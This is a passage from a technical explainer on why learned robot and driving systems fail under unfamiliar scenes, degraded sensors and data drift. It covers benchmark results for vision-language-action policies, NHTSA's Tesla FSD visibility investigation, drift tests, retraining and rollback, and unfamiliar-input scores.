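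| Policy | Source | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 93.3 |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.1 |
| MCF-Proto | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 93.3 |
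| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 |

On unaltered tasks, π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time, OpenVLA-OFT 97.1% and ΔWAM 98.2%. Changing the background lowered the newer models' success rates only slightly. Changing the lighting also had a mild effect on many of them. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 88.7% of the lighting variants, ABot-M0 on 94.9% and MCF-Proto on 98.3%.

A moved camera is harder to handle because it changes how positions in the image correspond to the arm's motions. A mug that appears in the middle of the image is now in a different place relative to the arm, so the motion that used to reach it will miss. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which moving the camera cut its policy's success rate from about 89% to 9.8%, while changes in light, background and image noise each lowered it by less than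 two percentage points.

A second camera on the robot's wrist offers some protection, since it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded on 56.4% of the moved-camera variants, and the version without one succeeded on 10.4%. Fei and colleagues also replaced the main camera's picture with a black image, and three policies with working wrist cameras still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks.

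Other results suggest that the policies had memorised where things usually are. For five of the ten models, adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target object caused a large drop. When the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success hardly changed on the group of LIBERO tasks that vary the object. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

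So a policy may score well on reworded instructions partly because it ignores the wording. In a warehouse, such a policy could repeatedly pick the wrong product without the hesitation or jerky motion that might alert an operator.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT. If two changes acted independently and each left 80% of the original success rate, the pair should leave 64%. The measured success rates for pairs were consistently lower than this multiplication predicts. A factory that tests a new lamp and a new camera bracket separately may therefore overestimate how well the robot will work with both.

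Unfamiliar scenes do not always cause failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulated scenes with the same seven types of change, and it succeeded 751 times (54%). That is far better than its overall score of 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues used a version tuned to ten particular tasks and chose their own settings for the changes. The difference still shows how much a headline failure rate can depend on the tasks and on how severe the changes are.

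All these results come from simulation. Evidence from physical robots is much thinner. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting poses. The study was designed to predict failures rather than rank the policies, but its results imply how often they failed. A predictor that called every run a failure would score an F1 of 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for a related model, π0-FAST. Such a predictor has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of runs that failed, so about 58% of the π0 runs and 62% of the π0-FAST runs must have failed. Without matching runs in unaltered scenes, nobody can tell how many of these failures the changes caused.

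### Will more training data fix this?

A common reply is that these failures result from small, uniform training sets. If a policy trains on many camera positions, a new position is no longer unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues found support for this in research on vision models, where robustness often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied data.

Fei and colleagues tested the idea by further training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs they had generated in varied scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with noisy images. The score across the whole benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. This result is encouraging for plants where cameras will shift a little over the years.

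The same extra data helped much less with changes in the arm's starting pose, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data also came from the same automated process that produced the test variants. The high camera score therefore shows that a policy can learn a type of variation that engineers know how to generate, but it is weaker evidence about variations nobody has thought of. Combinations of changes are also difficult, because seven factors with ten settings each give ten million possible scenes, and the paired tests suggest that coping with each change alone is not enough.

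Results from 2026 also show that design can matter as much as the amount of data. By changing how the policy learns from its errors during training, ΔWAM succeeded on 96.2% of the variants with a changed starting pose, 6.5 points above its best competitor, without the large-scale robot pretraining used by several rival models. When the camera moved, however, the best competing policy beat it by 14.9 points. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes differences in robustness to how a policy uses the output of its vision-language model, rather than to that model itself. The paper still predicts, without testing it, that larger and more varied robot datasets would reduce its own policy's failures when objects move.

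On the real Franka arm, broad training data did not make π0 ready for a new room, but a small amount of local data made a large difference. π0's developers had already trained it on a large body of robot demonstrations, and Rajaprakash and colleagues started from a version meant for the same type of robot set-up. It never succeeded in their preliminary tests. After they trained it further on 20 demonstrations from their own laboratory, it completed some of the altered tasks. π0-FAST had some successes without any extra training.

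The cheapest remedy for a factory may be to keep the scene familiar. A rigid camera mount and a fixed starting pose remove two of the most damaging changes in these tests without requiring new training images. Mobile robots and farm machines are less able to do this because their cameras move through uncontrolled scenes.

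## What happens when sensors degrade?

A faulty sensor can give a learned model unfamiliar data from a familiar scene. Dirt may cover the lens, a knock may turn the mounting bracket, or the calibration may drift. Some faults remove information, so the machine may drive or reach into something. Others produce false detections, which usually make the machine stop unnecessarily. Others shift the measured positions of real objects, so the machine acts in the wrong place.

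### Cameras

Most camera faults remove information. Mud on a lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a soft grey patch that makes objects look fainter. When a driverless truck leaves a cold store, moisture can condense on the lens and block the camera's whole view.

Glare removes information in two ways. A pixel that has reached its maximum value gives the same reading whatever is in front of it. Light scattered inside the lens also brightens the rest of the image, which lowers contrast. If a worker has brightness L₁ and the wall behind him has brightness L₂, the contrast between them is

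C = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

If a camera records brightness values of 60 and 40 for a person and the background, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.2. If low sun adds 200 to both values, the difference is still 20 but the sum rises from 100 to 500, so the contrast falls to 0.04. A person detector may then miss the person.

Low light makes images noisier. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from image to image, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Noise can hide a faint crack or produce specks that a defect detector flags on a good part. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. On a conveyor running at 2 metres per second, a 20-millisecond exposure blurs each part by 4 cm.

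If a camera's mount shifts, the image stays sharp but objects appear in the wrong place. When the camera turns by an angle θ, an object at distance d appears to move sideways by about d × tan θ. One degree at 2 metres gives an error of 3.5 cm, enough for a suction cup to miss the edge of a carton. Tilt can matter more on a truck that estimates distance from where a person's feet meet the floor. For a camera 1.5 metres up, one degree of unnoticed tilt can make a worker 10 metres away appear to be 11.3 metres away, and the truck will brake late.

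### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Airborne dust, fog and spray reflect some of the light, which adds points to the scan where there is no solid object. They also weaken the rest of the pulse, which removes points further away.

In uniform fog, the fraction of light remaining after a distance d is e^(−βd), where β is larger for thicker fog. An object's contrast in a camera image fades by roughly the same factor. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so the fraction remaining is e^(−2βd). With β at 0.05 per metre, an object 30 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast, while the lidar pulse keeps about 5% of its strength. A lidar's range can therefore shrink quickly as fog thickens, although it may still detect the object before the camera does, because it supplies its own light and can register very weak returns.

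Many lidars record several returns from one pulse, so the software can discard a faint early return from dust and keep a later one from the wall behind it. The same filter may also discard returns from a cable or a wire fence. Dense dust is harder to filter because it can look like a solid surface. A mine truck that stops for every cloud raised by the truck ahead will hold up traffic on the whole haul road, so its operators have a reason to filter more aggressively. If they filter too aggressively, they will also remove the returns from a person standing in the cloud.

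Smooth surfaces cause different errors. Polished steel can deflect a lidar pulse away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the scan, and a robot may drive into the steel if its software treats gaps as free space. The deflected pulse can also hit another object and return by the same route. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places that object behind the steel. A glass door may let most of the light through, so the robot maps the corridor beyond and plans a route through the glass.

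Dust and fog interfere less with radar. A common type uses radio waves about 4 mm long, much larger than the particles, so most of the signal passes through. However, radar is poor at resolving fine detail. The smallest angle that a simple radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With an antenna 8 cm wide, that is 0.05 radians, or a metre at a distance of 20 metres. A worker's reflection may therefore merge with the much stronger reflection from a steel rack beside them. The signal can also bounce off metal walls and create ghost objects that make the truck brake. Wet mud or ice on the radar's cover weakens the signal and can hide real objects.

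### Depth cameras and force sensors

A stereo depth camera compares the images from two lenses. It calculates the distance Z to a point from

Z = fB / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and s is how far the point shifts between the two images. Take a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart. A point 1 metre away shifts by 30 pixels, and a point 3 metres away shifts by 10. If heat or a knock moves one lens enough to reduce every shift by a single pixel, the nearer point appears about 3 cm too far away and the other one 33 cm too far.

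Stereo cameras need visible texture to measure depth. On a plain white carton, the software may find no matching points and leave a hole in the depth image. On a repeating pattern, such as a stack of identical trays, it may match the wrong points and place the surface at a false depth. Some depth cameras project their own pattern of infrared dots, but sunlight can make the dots undetectable, and shrink wrap or shiny metal scatters them. A package-picking robot will then rank its possible picks using false measurements.

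A force sensor in a robot's wrist measures how much a piece of metal bends. Overloads and temperature changes can shift its zero point or change its sensitivity, so that it keeps giving readings but they are wrong. Suppose a polishing arm must press with 20 newtons, about the weight of 2 kg. If the sensor reads 5 newtons too high, the arm presses with only 15 and leaves the part rough. Low readings are more dangerous. An arm that should stop when it meets 100 newtons of resistance will push with 125 before stopping if its sensor reads 20% low.

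### When a second sensor helps

Engineers often combine sensors so that one can compensate for another's errors. Suppose a truck's camera and lidar each miss 1% of people and each report a person in 2% of empty scenes. If their errors are independent and the truck stops whenever either one reports a person, it misses 0.01% of people and stops unnecessarily in about 4% of empty scenes. If it stops only when both report a person, false stops fall to 0.04%, but it misses about 2% of people, twice the rate of either sensor alone.

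The errors are rarely independent. A dust cloud can blind the camera and the lidar together, and both may sit on the same bracket or draw power from the same supply. Safety engineers use a beta factor, β, for the share of failures that come from a common cause. (It is unrelated to the fog coefficient above.) If each sensor misses people with probability p, the chance that both miss is approximately

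βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and the shared fraction β at one tenth, the probability of a joint miss is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if the misses were independent. Adding a second camera does little about dust. Radar would help more, since fine dust hardly affects it, although a thick coat of wet mud might still disable all three sensors.

Combining sensors also introduces new errors. If a truck is moving at 2 metres per second and the clocks in its lidar and camera differ by a tenth of a second, the two sensors will locate the same pallet at points 20 cm apart. The software may then treat it as two pallets, or reject a correct detection because the two positions don't match.

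A learned model may depend on one sensor even when its developers gave it several. If clean camera images are enough to find nearly every person in the training set, training does little to teach the model to find people from lidar alone. The dependence can be partial. In the simulations by Fei and colleagues, some policies with wrist cameras still completed part of their tasks after losing the main camera.

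Developers can reduce a model's dependence on any one sensor by randomly blanking each sensor during training, which forces the model to use the others. But a dirty lens or a tilted lidar still sends plausible-looking data, which is harder to recognise as faulty than a blank input, and a model trained to handle only blank inputs may keep relying on it. A more useful test would add realistic dirt, glare and tilt to one sensor at a time and measure how often the machine still stops for a person.

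### Sensor self-checks

The simplest self-checks test whether new data is still arriving. A camera that keeps sending its last image can make an aisle look empty indefinitely, so engineers attach a counter or time stamp to each image and program the system to raise an alarm if it stops advancing. This check can't detect that a camera is covered in mud, because the camera is still sending new images.

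An inspection station can test its measurements directly with a reference target. For example, it might photograph a printed pattern before each shift and compare the pattern's position, brightness and sharpness with stored values. This will reveal a camera that has turned or a lamp that is fading. It won't catch dirt outside the part of the image where the target appears, or a knock to the camera later in the shift. The target can also get dirty, and then a working camera will fail the test.

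The usual reference for a force sensor is no load. The arm holds still in free space, and the software sets the reading to zero after allowing for the tool's weight. This corrects a shifted zero point but cannot reveal a change in sensitivity, because a sensor that reads 20% low also reads zero when nothing touches it. To find that error, someone has to hang a known weight on the arm. If the tool is resting on a part during zeroing, the software will subtract that contact force from every later reading.

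Lens contamination tests check for patches that stay fixed in the image while the scene moves, or for areas that have lost their sharp edges. Some lidars measure how much light their front window scatters. The moving-scene test works poorly on a parked truck, because the image stays still even when the lens is clean. A sharpness test can flag a clean lens as dirty when the camera faces a bare wall. Both image tests may miss a thin, even film of oil or dust that lowers contrast everywhere. A clean lens can also pass every contamination test while fog hides the road.

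Cross-checks compare readings from different sensors. If the lidar detects a solid surface five metres ahead and the camera model detects open floor, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Some disagreements are harmless, such as when a plastic curtain blocks light but lets radar through. Engineers therefore allow some tolerance, which can let small faults go undetected. A cross-check can also miss a fault when two sensors fail from the same cause, because both may give the same wrong reading.

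Another option is to train a model to judge from the images whether visibility is good enough. This covers fog and glare as well as dirt, but the check is then learned too and can fail in conditions missing from its training data.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

The best-documented failure of such a check involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver supervises. FSD relies on cameras, as Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" that was supposed to recognise when the cameras' performance had deteriorated and warn the driver.

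In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating four crashes of cars that had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust while using FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that one crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters story on KSL. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. It counts nine crashes, two identified through Tesla and the rest through mandatory crash reports or the media, and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

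In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Obstacle detection and the warning that detection was unreliable depended on the same cameras, so one cause disabled both.

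A late alert is of little use because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second. Even if the driver immediately brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres to stop.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the system.

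Tesla also claimed to investors in April 2025 that it had a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare, according to NHTSA's summary closing the first phase of the investigation. Working from raw sensor readings may well preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover light that dust blocked from reaching the lens, or detail in a pixel that has already reached its maximum.

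These figures do not give the system's miss rate, because the nine cases are all crashes and leave out every occasion when the system warned a driver in time. They may also leave out some crashes. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The cases do show that the check failed in glare and fog, which are ordinary conditions that a developer should have anticipated.

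NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. One concerns two components named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the classification threshold, and how often the components were right and wrong. These questions suggest that the components were themselves learned from data. In another request, the agency asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. If Tesla raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, warnings would predictably come later, but nothing yet published shows that it did.

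In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Detecting the degradation correctly may not help if the driver overlooks the warning. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly cautions against concluding from the title that Tesla knew dropping radar was a mistake, since the contents are not public and the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow scenario.

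Tesla maintains that the driver remains in charge. It has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Ott was writing about a separate investigation into traffic violations, but the argument applies here too. Its weakness is that a driver can't easily tell when the software can no longer detect the road. The argument also conflicts with Tesla's publicity. NHTSA asks the company to justify several public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post about the software struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

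Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting, individual crashes and false detections. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an October overview, lists no step in the investigation after the March upgrade.

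In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to a first group of users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version handles speed better in bad weather and improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. These are Tesla's own claims, and neither shows how reliably the car detects that its cameras have degraded. The notes also describe less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles, although Tesla relies on an attentive driver as the safeguard when the cameras fail.

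## How does training data go out of date?

A machine's accuracy can fall while its sensors work normally and its software stays the same, because the products and surroundings no longer match the training data. This drift has many ordinary causes:

- A supplier switches from brown cartons to glossy white ones.
- A cutting tool wears, so good parts come out with a rougher surface.
- Managers move a storage rack, and a driverless truck's camera now records a different background.
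- Low winter sun comes through a skylight, but the engineers took their training images in June.
- A technician replaces a broken camera with a newer model that renders colours differently.
- A warehouse issues dark winter jackets, but the truck's person detector learned from images of people in yellow vests.

Training sets are often too small to cover such changes in advance. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes assembly-line inspection models whose training images may be only a fraction of a percent of those they will process in their lifetime. Outdoor scenes change even when the camera is fixed. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), a model trained on wildlife photographs from July 2017 did worse on photographs from 2019. The paper attributes the decline to background changes,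 such as different vegetation and objects that had moved.

### When the right answer changes

If workers switch to dark jackets, engineers can add pictures of the new jackets to the training set and keep the old labels, because a worker in a dark jacket is still a person. A revised defect standard is harder to handle because it makes some of the old labels wrong. Adding new images to the old set would train the model on contradictory answers, so someone has to relabel or discard the old images.

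Standards can also differ between kinds of part. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) is about used parts that a company restores for resale. One slightly worn casting was acceptable despite its irregular surface, but the model had probably learned to associate such irregularities with defects.

Wear in the robot itself can also change which picks succeed. Li and colleagues examined the failed picks of Amazon's Robin arms and traced a sizeable share to causes that their success model did not measure, such as worn suction cups. The images stay the same, so this change can be detected only from the record of successful and failed picks.

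### Two inspection lines that lost accuracy

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) reports test results for models built for two real inspection lines. One line checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks, and the other checks glass bottles packed in boxes. Before trying a model on the line, the engineers required an F1 score of at least 90% on held-back images, counted by whole image rather than by pixel. The models scored 93.2% and 93.3%. During on-site testing, the score fell to about 46% for the sticks and 76.6% for the bottles.

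On the stick line, a slightly damaged ink dispenser had begun to smudge the prints. The defective sticks in the training set mostly had pale, off-centre or partly erased prints, so the model had never learned to reject smudges. On the bottle line, the ambient light had changed and the camera's exposure setting no longer suited it. A new defect, an open mark in the body of the bottle, had also appeared.

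The researchers deliberately collected these production images, 356 of sticks and 455 of bottles, while the models were performing badly, so the scores don't show a typical rate of decay. The ranking of the two lines also depends on the measure. Other figures in the paper imply that the stick model classified about 76% of the production images correctly and the bottle model about 67%.

The evidence from Robin shows a smaller and less clear effect. Li and colleagues compared success models trained on older and more recent picks. On picks near the centre of a package, the older model had an AUROC of 72.5% and the newer one 75.5%. But the older model also had less training data (about 230,000 picks against 395,000), and the newer model did no better on picks spread across the package.

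### How a drift test works

A basic drift test has four steps:

1. Choose features, which are numbers that describe each image. Average brightness and sharpness are simple ones. Engineers can also use the numbers that a neural network computes inside itself, or the model's outputs, such as the share of parts it rejects.
2. Keep a reference sample from a period when people had confirmed that the machine was working well.
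3. Compute the same features for a recent window, such as the last 400 parts.
4. Compare the two samples, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the feature is the average brightness of each casting's image, which varies from casting to casting with a standard deviation of σ. As a lamp ages, the typical brightness falls by 0.3σ. This shift can't be detected from a single image because, if brightness follows a bell curve, about 38% of the images in the reference period were already at least 0.3σ darker than average.

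The average of many images varies much less than a single image does. For n independent images, its standard error (the typical size of its random fluctuations) is

σ / √n = σ / √400 = 0.05σ

The shift is therefore 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 standard errors. If the lamp had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance about twice in a billion tests. This calculation treats the reference average as exact. If the reference sample also has 400 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07σ and the shift is about 4.2 standard errors, which is still strong evidence of a change.

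A threshold of three standard errors gives roughly one false alarm in 370 tests for a single feature. With 20 independent features, about one in 19 checks of the full set gives a false alarm, so engineers need a higher threshold when they monitor many features. Comparing averages also misses some changes. A flickering lamp, for example, may widen the spread of brightness without changing the average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this because it compares the whole distributions. It measures the largest gap, across all possible values, between the shares of the two samples that fall below a given value.

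The example depends on the 400 images being independent. Images of 400 different castings may come close, but consecutive frames from a truck's camera do not. At ten frames a second, 400 frames cover only 40 seconds, and each one looks much like the last. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of r, and the correlation fades steadily with distance in time, the frames carry about as much information as

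n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent images. With r at 0.95, the 400 frames are worth only about ten. The true standard error is then about 0.31σ, and the shift is slightly less than one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, but an engineer who assumed independence would report six standard errors.

Sinha and colleagues point out a related problem. Developers usually shuffle training images from many trips in varied weather, but a vehicle is likely to meet only one kind of weather on a given trip. A test that compares images from a rainy hour with the whole training set may raise an alarm even though the set contains plenty of rain. Engineers can reduce both problems by drawing the recent images from many hours and comparing them with reference images from similar conditions.

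The reference sample should also stay fixed until someone has a reason to replace it. If a feature drifts by 0.01σ a day, a comparison with the previous week shows a difference of only 0.07σ, about one standard error with 400 images in each sample. That test may miss the drift for months, even as the total passes one standard deviation.

### Why an alarm does not measure accuracy

A new lamp may make cracks easier to find, but the drift test will still raise an alarm. The test will also raise an alarm for trivial changes if it has enough images. For example, with 40,000 independent images, a shift of 0.03σ in the mean is six standard errors.

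On the two inspection lines, too, an image's unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of whether the model would misclassify it. Abbassi and colleagues built a filter that assessed each image separately and rejected those that differed too much from the training set. It rejected about 59% of the production images of bottles, but the inspection model had classified more than half of the rejected images correctly. On the stick line, the model misclassified about 19% of the images that the filter accepted.

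Checking whether a model's accuracy has fallen requires comparing its outputs with the correct answers, or labels. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) notes that this is not feasible when labels are missing or delayed. A robot arm's software can record within seconds whether a pick succeeded, but a crack that an inspection system misses may not be discovered until a customer returns the part months later, if at all.

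The labels a factory does collect may also be one-sided. If workers recheck only rejected parts, the factory learns how many good parts the machine rejects but not how many defective ones it passes. One remedy is to recheck a random sample of passed parts. If 0.5% of passed parts are defective and workers recheck 200 a day, they will find about one defective part a day. If the rate doubles, they will find about two, and it may take a week or more to distinguish the increase from chance.

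Late labels also delay the evaluation of updated models. If labels take two weeks to arrive, engineers who install a new model on 1 March will have no labelled results from it until 15 March. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) therefore separate checks that need labels from checks on the incoming data, which can run immediately. These data checks can catch a broken data feed, but they can't show that the new model is more accurate.

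### What can go wrong with retraining

The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining at fixed intervals from retraining when a drift detector raises an alarm. It also distinguishes training on a sliding window of recent data from training on the full history. A model trained on a sliding window adapts faster, but by late summer a three-month window contains no winter images.

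Labelling new images is expensive, so some developers use the model's own predictions as labels. Abbassi and colleagues tried this on all the production images from each line, then on a filtered set that left out low-confidence predictions and images too unlike the original training data.

| Line | Model | F1, original images (%) | F1, production images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks | Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 |
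| Sticks | Retrained on all images | 91.7 | 48.8 |
| Sticks | Retrained on filtered images | 88.0 | 59.7 |
| Bottles | Before retraining | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Bottles | Retrained on all images | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Bottles | Retrained on filtered images | 93.8 | 79.1 |

Without the filter, retraining made the bottle model worse on both old and new images, because about a third of its self-made labels were wrong. Filtering helped on both lines, although about 15% of the labels that passed the filter were still wrong. The stick model lost about five points on the original data and fell below the engineers' own minimum of 90%, although the paper's abstract claims that the method does not compromise performance on that data.

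Abbassi and colleagues still recommend using the retrained stick model because, they say, future sticks will probably resemble recent ones. They also recommend alerting the maintenance team to the underlying fault. I think the retrained model makes sense only as a stopgap, because once someone repairs the ink dispenser, the prints should look as they did before, and the original model is better at judging those.

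In *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran propose adapting a defect detector to shifted images without any new labels, including labels the model makes itself. This adaptation may help after a change of lamp, but it cannot teach a model a revised defect standard, because unlabelled images contain no information about the revision.

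**Lost skills.** Training a model on a new product changes the same internal numbers it used for earlier products, so it can get worse at inspecting them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) tested nine kinds of defect detector, training them on a series of products one after another. With simple updating, the average AUROC was 58.8%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. It rose to 73.7% when the detectors also trained on stored images of earlier products (replay) or kept a separate record of each product's normal appearance. For three products presented from easiest to hardest, later training lowered the scores on earlier products by about 29 points with simple updating and by about 5 with these protections. The tests did not include new cameras or revised quality standards.

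**Faults that become normal.** Suppose a factory's inspection system compares each part with stored examples of good ones. If the factory updates the system with recent parts that nobody has checked, and some have smudged prints, the system will store the smudges as examples of normal printing. It will then pass parts with similar smudges, because they closely match a stored example. Sadeghian and colleagues likewise argue that a model shouldn't adapt to corrupted data, because a fault upstream changes the inputs but not the relationship that the model should learn.

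A robot arm collects results only for the picks it attempts, so its own choices shape its training data. Robin's picks were mostly near the centre of a package. Li and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 80.2% on picks spread across the package when trained on that record, and 84.8% when trained on their more varied set. Gathering varied data also means more failed picks. In a fleet trial with about 1.16 million picks per method, the learned ranking failed about 7,000 more times when the arms tried picks all over the package than when they stayed near the centre.

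Retraining can change a model's output on any input. For example, a person detector may improve on average but get worse at finding people who are crouching. Safety tests of the earlier version do not rule this out, and an alarm threshold based on that version's scores may no longer suit the new one. Hodge and colleagues say that developers must maintain the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, throughout the system's operational life. Whether an update legally requires a new approval is a separate question.

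### Staged release and rollback

In a careful update, engineers first run the new model on a stored collection of old cases, including past failures, rare products and difficult images of people. They compare its results with the old model's case by case because an average score can hide new mistakes. A model that corrects 15 old errors and introduces 10 new ones has a better score, but one of the new errors may be a failure to detect a worker.

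A model's perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence that it is reliable. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 images of people. Three hundred consecutive frames of the same person would support a much weaker claim because they are not independent.

The engineers can then run the new model on live data without letting it control the machine. This works well for inspection because they can compare both models' results on the same part. It is less informative for a robot arm because they can't tell whether a pick would have succeeded if the arm never tried it. For an arm, they need trials with real picks, such as those in the test cells that Li and colleagues used.

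The next step is a canary release, in which the new model controls a small share of the machines. Amazon could compare methods on more than a million picks each, enough to clearly distinguish a difference of half a percentage point from chance. A plant with 5,000 picks per model would often see a difference that large between two identical models.

If the new model does worse, the engineers roll back to the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues propose a policy that retrains a model only when a detector has signalled drift, enough labels have arrived and measured accuracy has fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model. Every retrained model goes through a two-stage canary release. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the policy blocks retraining until the data recovers or a long time limit expires.

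Their results are mixed. They tested the policy on 13 general data streams, not factory images, and counted penalties for wrong predictions, retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The policy retrained prematurely, before any real drift had begun, an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained after every drift alarm. When the penalty for retraining was high, it beat three simpler policies on four streams, within a limited range of penalties. When the penalty for one retraining was no higher than for one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage and rollback improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to test recovery from corrupted data, the policy did roll back, but simpler retraining policies still did better.

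These scores weighted every wrong prediction equally, so they are of little use for judging a person detector. Rollback also restores the old model's weaknesses. If a warehouse has switched to dark jackets and the old detector misses people wearing them, rolling back will bring back those misses.

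## How can a machine tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A drift test compares hundreds of images with a reference sample, but before a robot arm grips a parcel, the system has to check a single image. A runtime monitor is software or hardware that watches a machine in use and raises an alarm when the machine seems unreliable. Many monitors compute a score for how unfamiliar each image looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that trigger an alarm, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous inputs that fail to trigger one.

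### Scores from the model's outputs

The cheapest scores use numbers that a classifier computes anyway. If its raw scores for K labels are f₁ to f_K, the softmax function converts them into shares:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The monitor checks the largest share and raises an alarm if it is low. It misses mistakes where the largest share is high, such as the tyre that gets a 95% share for "soft bag".

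The energy score keeps something that softmax throws away, which is the overall level of the raw scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In its simplest form, the energy of an input x is

E(x) = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose a parcel classifier gives a familiar box the raw scores 4, 1 and 0, and gives a tyre 1, −2 and −3. Each of the tyre's scores is 3 lower than the box's, but the gaps between the scores are the same.

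| Input | Raw scores | Largest share | Log of the sum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4.07 | −4.07 |
| Tyre | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 1.07 | −1.07 |

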